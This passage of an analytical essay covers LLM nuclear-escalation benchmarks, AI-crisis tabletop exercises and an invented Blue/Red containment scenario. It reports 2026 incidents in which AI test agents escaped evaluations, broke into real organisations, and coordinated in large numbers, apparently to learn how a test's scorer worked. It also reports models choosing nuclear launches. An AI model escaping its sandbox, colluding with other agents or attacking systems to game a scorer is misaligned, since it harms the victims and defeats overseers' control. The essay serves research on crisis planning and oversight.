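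The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Almost all of these were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9 per cent of answers, but it also recommended no escalation most often, in 58 per cent.

The models often answered the same prompt differently, and all five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Some variation was inevitable because the researchers shuffled the options each time and used a setting that makes output vary, but a staff officer who asks a model once would not know whether the next answer would be the same. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That may be a sensible reading of North Korea's position or a stereotype from the training text, and the benchmark has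 no correct answers that could settle which it is.

This design doesn't reward firing, and it doesn't play out how an enemy might exploit restraint or reply to a nuclear strike. The results therefore concern opening advice and can't show whether a model would keep a war limited once it had started. The prompts' wording may still produce some of the nuclear answers, since two of the three versions of each escalation prompt mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. Including that possibility increased the share of nuclear answers for three of the models.

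### A launch that nobody can answer

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested whether a model's decision depends on the language of the prompt. Nine models advised Alpha, which was competing with Beta for a resource called oranium. Each side could apply pressure from 0 (passing) to 8 (full-scale war). Only Alpha could arm nuclear weapons, at level 9, and launch them, at level 10. Touchent wrote the first nine rounds in advance, and each model decided only the tenth and final round, with Alpha already armed. He ran each combination of model, language and starting position 30 times.

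In English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs when the two sides were level and in 40 per cent when Alpha was far ahead. In Japanese, the figures were 17 per cent and zero. Gemini Pro 3.1's launch rate fell from 53 to 13 per cent when Alpha was ahead, but rose to 100 per cent with French and Portuguese prompts. The other Claude models also launched less often in Japanese, except where they launched in neither language. Five models launched in most runs whatever the language.

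Touchent then told Sonnet which language to reason in. With an English prompt and Alpha ahead, Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. A slanted translation can't explain the difference, because the prompt stayed in English. But Sonnet had launched in only 40 per cent of runs on the original English prompt, so the rate more than doubled when it was told to write out its analysis in English, an instruction unrelated to war.

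He also found that when Sonnet used moral vocabulary in English, it launched in 1 of 13 runs, compared with 11 of 17 when it didn't. This finding is weaker than it looks because he chose the keywords after reading the answers, and they include words such as "excessive", which a model would naturally use to explain why it had not launched.

The rules build in the containment assumption by making it impossible for the war to spread. Only Alpha has an arsenal, and the game has no eleventh round. Under the prompt, there is no retaliation, and a launch eliminates Beta and wins the game for Alpha immediately. Touchent chose this design so that only language would vary, and it works well for that purpose. He says that launching is always an optimal move, so a high launch rate is roughly what we should expect under these rules.

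The position in which Alpha is ahead is more revealing, because the rules don't require a launch there. A side gains oranium only by applying more pressure than its opponent, and Beta cannot go above 8, so if Alpha also plays 8, Beta gains nothing and Alpha is certain to win. Yet GPT-5.2 launched in every English run. In one published answer it justified this by the "residual uncertainty" of doing anything else, although playing 8 carried no risk of losing. Sonnet made the same mistake in some runs. Destroying a country because of a misread rule would be a worrying error in an adviser, whatever one thinks of the game.

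### One model under several sets of rules

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, so it shows how much the design can change the result.

| Design | Could the other side fire back? | How it ended | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | No opponent | After one answer | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Yes, if the game continued | Decisive lead or turn 40 | 1 of 6 appearances |
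| Payne, deadline | Yes, if the game continued | Decisive lead or deadline | 8 of 8 appearances |
| Touchent | No | Immediately after one choice | 93–100% of runs, depending on language and position |

Part of the gap arises because one study counts games and another counts single answers, and a long game offers more chances to use nuclear weapons. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using them on each turn would do so in about 20 per cent of games lasting 11 turns, the average length of Payne's games with a deadline. That is still far below eight out of eight. The prompts, scenarios and settings also differed, so the table can't show which rule mattered most. Any estimate of how likely GPT-5.2 is to use nuclear weapons depends heavily on which study it comes from.

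### What models can stand in for

The studies are most useful as evidence about models that someone might use. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Jensen and colleagues point out, but a model could still write the assessment or the list of options that a leader reads. It therefore matters that a model's advice can change with the language, the country named or a second request. The evidence is still indirect. Touchent presented his problem as a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike, so his launch rates do not show what a model would tell an official who asked directly. Payne expected newer versions to replace his models soon, so a staff would have to test whichever model it meant to use.

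Models could also help wargame designers find faults in a game before any officers give up a week to play it. If a model keeps winning by threatening cities on the last turn, for example, the scoring is at fault. Designers could also rerun a game with and without a deadline, or with a real ceasefire rule, to see which changes affect the result. They would then know what to vary in the much smaller number of games they can run with people.

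The model games sample few players, which limits what they can show about leaders however many times they are run. The 115 teams in Schneider's experiment contained different people, with different experience and temperaments. Thirty runs of Claude Sonnet are thirty samples from one player, and the benchmark's 380,000 answers come from eight models. Repetition gives a precise estimate of what those eight models do with those prompts, but it doesn't make them more representative of a cabinet.

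The models' training data also contains much writing on nuclear strategy, including the work of Schelling and Kahn. Model output about credibility and escalation ladders may simply reproduce that literature, so the games are poor independent evidence for the theories. The argument that limits can hold also rests largely on fear, and the models have nothing to lose. Payne suggests that an absence of fear may explain why his models crossed the nuclear threshold so readily, though he allows that the human record of restraint may be partly due to luck.

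His 95 per cent is hard to compare with the 9 per cent in Schneider's second scenario, because her players made one plan with no score, while his models played for territory over many turns. Neither Payne nor Touchent had people play the same game under the same rules, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from machines being more willing than people to use nuclear weapons.

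## Modelling an AI incident that is assumed to be contained

AI systems can play in a wargame or cause the crisis it simulates. A designer who writes a crisis caused by AI has to decide how far it spreads, and the simplest choice is to assume that it doesn't. A contained AI incident is harm or unauthorised action by an AI system that a scenario treats as confined to one system, firm or country.

Containment can fail in two ways. In technical spread, the system reaches more machines, or the harm extends to more firms and countries. In political escalation, one government responds to another's supposed part in the incident, and the other responds in turn. Either can happen without the other. A laboratory might shut down an agent within an hour, but the incident could still escalate politically if the agent had entered another country's defence ministry systems. A fault could stop card payments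 in forty countries without causing a dispute if the governments agree on its cause.

Technical spread depends largely on things that a laboratory can control, at least in principle. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) groups them into a system's deployment context, its resources and opportunities for affecting the world, and its permissions. None of these determines how a foreign government will interpret an intruder in its network. A scenario writer with good grounds for assuming technical containment therefore needs separate grounds for assuming that governments will stay calm.

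### What the organisers fixed in published exercises

Many of the published exercises come from RAND. In its Infinite Potential series, officials and analysts work through two-hour simulated crises about advanced AI. Rich Girven, who works on the series, counts 52 sessions across nine scenarios. In one scenario, Robot Insurgency, about fifty people in four groups played the cabinet-level committee that advises the American president. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first turn opened with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were reported worldwide. The players did not know who was responsible.

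Their advice depended heavily on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they might need a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent was acting on its own, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They could hardly mobilise against China while cooperating closely with it, so they also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

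The second turn, set a week later, revealed that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled, and that they were spreading through networks worldwide and taking over factories. The organisers had written both turns in advance, so a group that had recommended confronting China would have received the same briefing as one that had waited. All four groups wanted a back channel to Beijing, but the exercise had no Chinese team that might have doubted the American explanation. Robot Insurgency therefore assumed that the technical incident would not be contained, and gave political escalation no chance to develop.

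(The groups were also very different. One consisted entirely of current and former officials, while nine of the twelve people in another were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues pool their views, so readers can't tell whether seniority changed the advice, as it may have done in the two Baltic discussions.)

Other RAND scenarios also settle the main question in the script. In a later *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten sessions with 119 participants in which an accidentally released AI-generated virus caused a global pandemic. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on its Societal Warfare games covers seven sessions in which China exploited Americans' grievances about AI and then physically attacked AI infrastructure. The organisers had decided that a state was responsible, but the players struggled to attribute the campaign in time to respond.

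*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty officials acting as cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download and that had few safeguards, so the government could no longer limit the attacks by putting pressure on one developer. This spread was again written into the scenario. Because the scenario named criminals as the attackers, the players had much less reason to ask whether a foreign state was responsible.

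A simulation in IST's *Responding to the Unknown* gave players ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, then added signs of foreign interference. This is a promising way to test whether players mistake an accident for an attack, though they would also need an opponent who could make the same mistake about them.

The American cybersecurity agency CISA has held two exercises on AI security incidents with companies and foreign partners, listed in *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that more than 50 specialists, including people from Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, took part in the first, in June 2024. They dealt with a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system and worked on sharing information, according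 to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. CISA did not disclose the details of the incident, so outsiders can't check what the agency assumed about containment. AI companies also hold private exercises. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that they are working through scenarios in which a rogue AI damages critical infrastructure, and that one subject is how to educate Congress afterwards.

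The players' limited options kept the conflict small in an exercise that CSIS ran with members of the US House of Representatives on 21 July 2026. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an AI agent, trained on Chinese doctrine and past Chinese hacking, that played Beijing in a Taiwan crisis in 2027. The agent attacked American ports and logistics deliberately, so this was not an AI incident in the sense used here. Both sides distributed tokens across ten targets, and a side needed a lead of three tokens to win a target. The American players spent their tokens on defence, and CSIS describes no way for them to retaliate. CSIS recommends that fuller exercises vary the escalation risk.

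Players had more freedom in Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build very advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games from 2020 to 2024. The players were mostly students, researchers and others with an interest in AI. Four teams represented two governments and two technology companies, and each chose its actions without knowing what the others would do that turn. In quite a few games, the side falling behind attacked to stop the leader. China sometimes responded violently when American companies raced ahead without addressing safety. Political escalation therefore began before the system that the attackers feared existed and needed to be contained.

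Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the teams' formal victory conditions among the game mechanics that contributed to these attacks. Dice usually determined whether the finished AI was safe, and the facilitator then told the closing story, so governments never had to deal with a dangerous system after it appeared. The facilitators had also designed the game, and they acknowledge that they pushed its stories in particular directions. They filled in a record form after only 17 of the 43 games, so some of the patterns they report depend on memory.

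In the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, a person plays the AI. Steven Adler, in *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk*, describes playing that role in a session with about a dozen people, including a president and a chief of staff. Dice had determined that his character would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. A player in that role can decide whether the AI tries to spread, rather than having a script decide it in advance. But Adler notes that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be, and the organisers fixed how fast the AI's abilities grew.

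As their organisers describe them, none of these exercises tested whether an AI incident would stay contained both technically and between governments. Work on scenario design has a similar gap. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) varies its crises along six axes, such as whether an actor intends the outcome and whether a human approves the decisive action. It has no axis for how far the incident spreads or for what another state believes about the cause, so a planner could vary all six and still assume containment in every scenario.

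### The breaches of 2026

Events in 2026 help to check the technical half of the assumption. In July, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) lists the breach among recent cases of loss of control, which it defines as AI systems pursuing objectives that their operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

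The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI did not establish that its own agents were probably responsible until the 20th, four days after the attack became public. It made a public statement the next day, and fuller reports followed on 26 August.

Anthropic's delay was longer, at least three months from the earliest evaluation involved. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). Code from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, September 2026), so the July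 count was either incomplete or soon out of date.

In both companies' tests, someone wrongly assumed that the agent was technically contained. If a scenario has the laboratory notice at once, know where its agent has been and tell the government the same day, it assumes a faster response than either company managed.

The motive was also hard to see from outside. METR, which could examine the agents' reasoning and messages, concluded that the July attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scorer worked. The victim of such an attack would see only hundreds of coordinated intruders, which could easily look like the work of a state.

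These events are much weaker evidence about political escalation, because Hugging Face is a company and not a foreign government. They are also a selected sample, because the record omits incidents that nobody has discovered or that a company has kept to itself.

On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). RAND's players had asked for something similar the year before. But a government can use the channel to explain only what it knows. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese ministry, and the channel had existed in July, the American government would probably have had nothing useful to tell Beijing until a week after the attack.

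### One incident played two ways

In this invented scenario, a laboratory in Blue is testing an AI agent when the agent gets into the network of Red's transport ministry.

In the first version, the briefing paper assures the players that the laboratory stopped the agent within six hours, that the agent left no copies of itself behind, and that Red's government knows where the agent came from and accepts that the intrusion was an accident. The players are Blue's ministers, a regulator and the laboratory's managers. They decide whether the laboratory may go on testing, who will investigate, what to tell the public and whether to compensate Red. Even if they decide badly, they cannot start a crisis. The after-action report will probably recommend better isolation and faster reporting, which may well be the right recommendations.

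The second version drops the assurances and puts a Red team in another room. Before play, the umpires draw a card that determines whether the agent left copies in Red's network, and do not show it to either team.

On the first day, Red's technicians find an intruder and can't tell who sent it. They can disconnect the ministry, which would disrupt the railways, or leave it connected and watch the intruder, hoping to learn more. Blue's government doesn't know about the incident yet. On the third day, the laboratory's staff notice that the agent has gone outside the test, but they don't know where it has been, and their lawyers want another week.

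Once the laboratory tells the government, Blue's ministers must choose between warning Red with incomplete information and waiting until they are sure the agent has stopped. A wrong warning will make Red less likely to believe the next one, but if the ministers wait and Red traces the agent first, their silence will look like guilt.

Red's leaders then have to judge whether the explanation is true, knowing that a government caught spying might also blame a test that went wrong. They can ask for the laboratory's logs, which would show what the model can do and which weaknesses it found in Red's defences. Blue could offer to remove any remaining copies of the agent, but its specialists would have to enter Red's government network, and Red may see that as a second intrusion. Red could instead disable the laboratory's servers to stop the agent at its source, but Blue might take that as an attack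 on its territory.

These decisions are missing from the first version, and each disappears because of a particular assurance.

| Decision found only in the second version | Who makes it | Assurance that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the ministry or watch the intruder | Red | The laboratory stopped the agent within six hours |
| Tell the government before the facts are clear | Laboratory | The laboratory stopped the agent within six hours |
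| Warn Red now or wait | Blue | Red already knows and accepts that it was an accident |
| Hand over the logs | Blue | Red already knows and accepts that it was an accident |
| Let Blue's specialists into the network | Red | The agent left no copies |
| Disable the laboratory's servers | Red | The agent has stopped, and Red accepts that it was an accident |
| Put forces on alert | Both | Red already knows and accepts that it was an accident |

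Some decisions appear in both versions but are harder in the second. For example, a public announcement mainly affects the laboratory's reputation in the first version, but in the second, Red's leaders may learn from it that Blue's agent has been in their ministry.

Much depends on whether Red finds the intruder before the laboratory knows that its agent is missing. Suppose that each has a constant chance of discovering the problem at any moment, that Red would take 3 days on average and that the laboratory would take 7. The probability that Red discovers it first is its rate of discovery divided by the two rates added together:

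(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/7) = 0.70

If the laboratory halves its average to 3.5 days, the probability falls to 54 per cent. So even a large improvement in monitoring leaves Red more likely than not to be first, and Blue needs further time to pass on a warning. The averages are made up, but as more companies publish incident reports, an organiser could use figures from those instead.

The second version can also show how much political escalation depends on technical spread. An organiser could run it many times, randomly varying whether the agent leaves copies and whether Blue's warning arrives before or after Red finds the agent. If Red's teams retaliate about as often without copies as with them, containing the agent does little to prevent a crisis between the governments. If they retaliate much less often when the warning comes first, faster reporting does more to prevent a crisis than it appears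 to in the first version.

Red's players must not see Blue's briefing because, as Schelling explained, anyone who knows the intrusion was an accident may respond too calmly.

### How far the nuclear record applies

The lesson about hidden premises from the wargame record applies almost unchanged to AI exercises, because the organisers' scripts, option menus and stopping points also determine how far a crisis goes.

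The record on misread signals should also apply here, because Red has to decide whether to believe a government with every reason to reassure it. Opponents misread accidents in Payne's tournament, and the hotline in Proud Prophet did not create trust. The prospects may be slightly better in an AI incident, because Red can check some of what Blue tells it. If Blue reports that it shut the agent down at noon, Red's technicians can see whether the activity stopped then. If it did, that would support Blue's claim to control the agent, though it would not prove that the intrusion was an accident.

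Nuclear war has an obvious threshold, but governments and companies have not agreed on one for AI incidents. Companies' safety frameworks contain no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, according to RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. The European officials spent time debating whether they were in a crisis and asked for triggers agreed in advance. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) proposes criteria and tests them on ten incidents, changing details such as the number of countries affected to see when the classification would change. (Its "escalation" means referring an incident upwards, not a rise in conflict.) Such criteria could help officials who have already agreed to use them, but by Schelling's reasoning, two hostile governments are unlikely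 to arrive at the same elaborate test independently.

States also break into each other's networks routinely. CSIS cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese-backed group with persistent access to communications, energy, transport and water systems. Analysts judged that the group was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. So an AI agent in a ministry's network, unlike a nuclear shell, would not cross a line that states have generally respected. Red's leaders may react less strongly because they are used to intruders. But they may also find an accident harder to believe, since espionage would be the more familiar explanation.

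In nuclear games, someone decides to use a nuclear weapon first, and much of the theory, including Costlow's list, concerns that person's reasoning. Nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face, so fear of retaliation could not have prevented the attack, although it might restrain governments afterwards. A crisis without a deliberate attacker could be easier to end, because both governments would want the agent stopped and neither would have to abandon a war aim.

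Umpires in a nuclear game have damage tables, but no comparable table exists for how far an AI agent will get. The figures in the 2026 reports come from particular models and tests, and newer models may behave differently. RAND warns that containment measures may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

It is also harder to tell when an AI incident is over. Showing that an agent is contained means showing that no copy is still running anywhere, and the people best placed to do that usually work for the company that lost control of it. If an exercise ends when the company reports success, the organisers have assumed that the report is correct.
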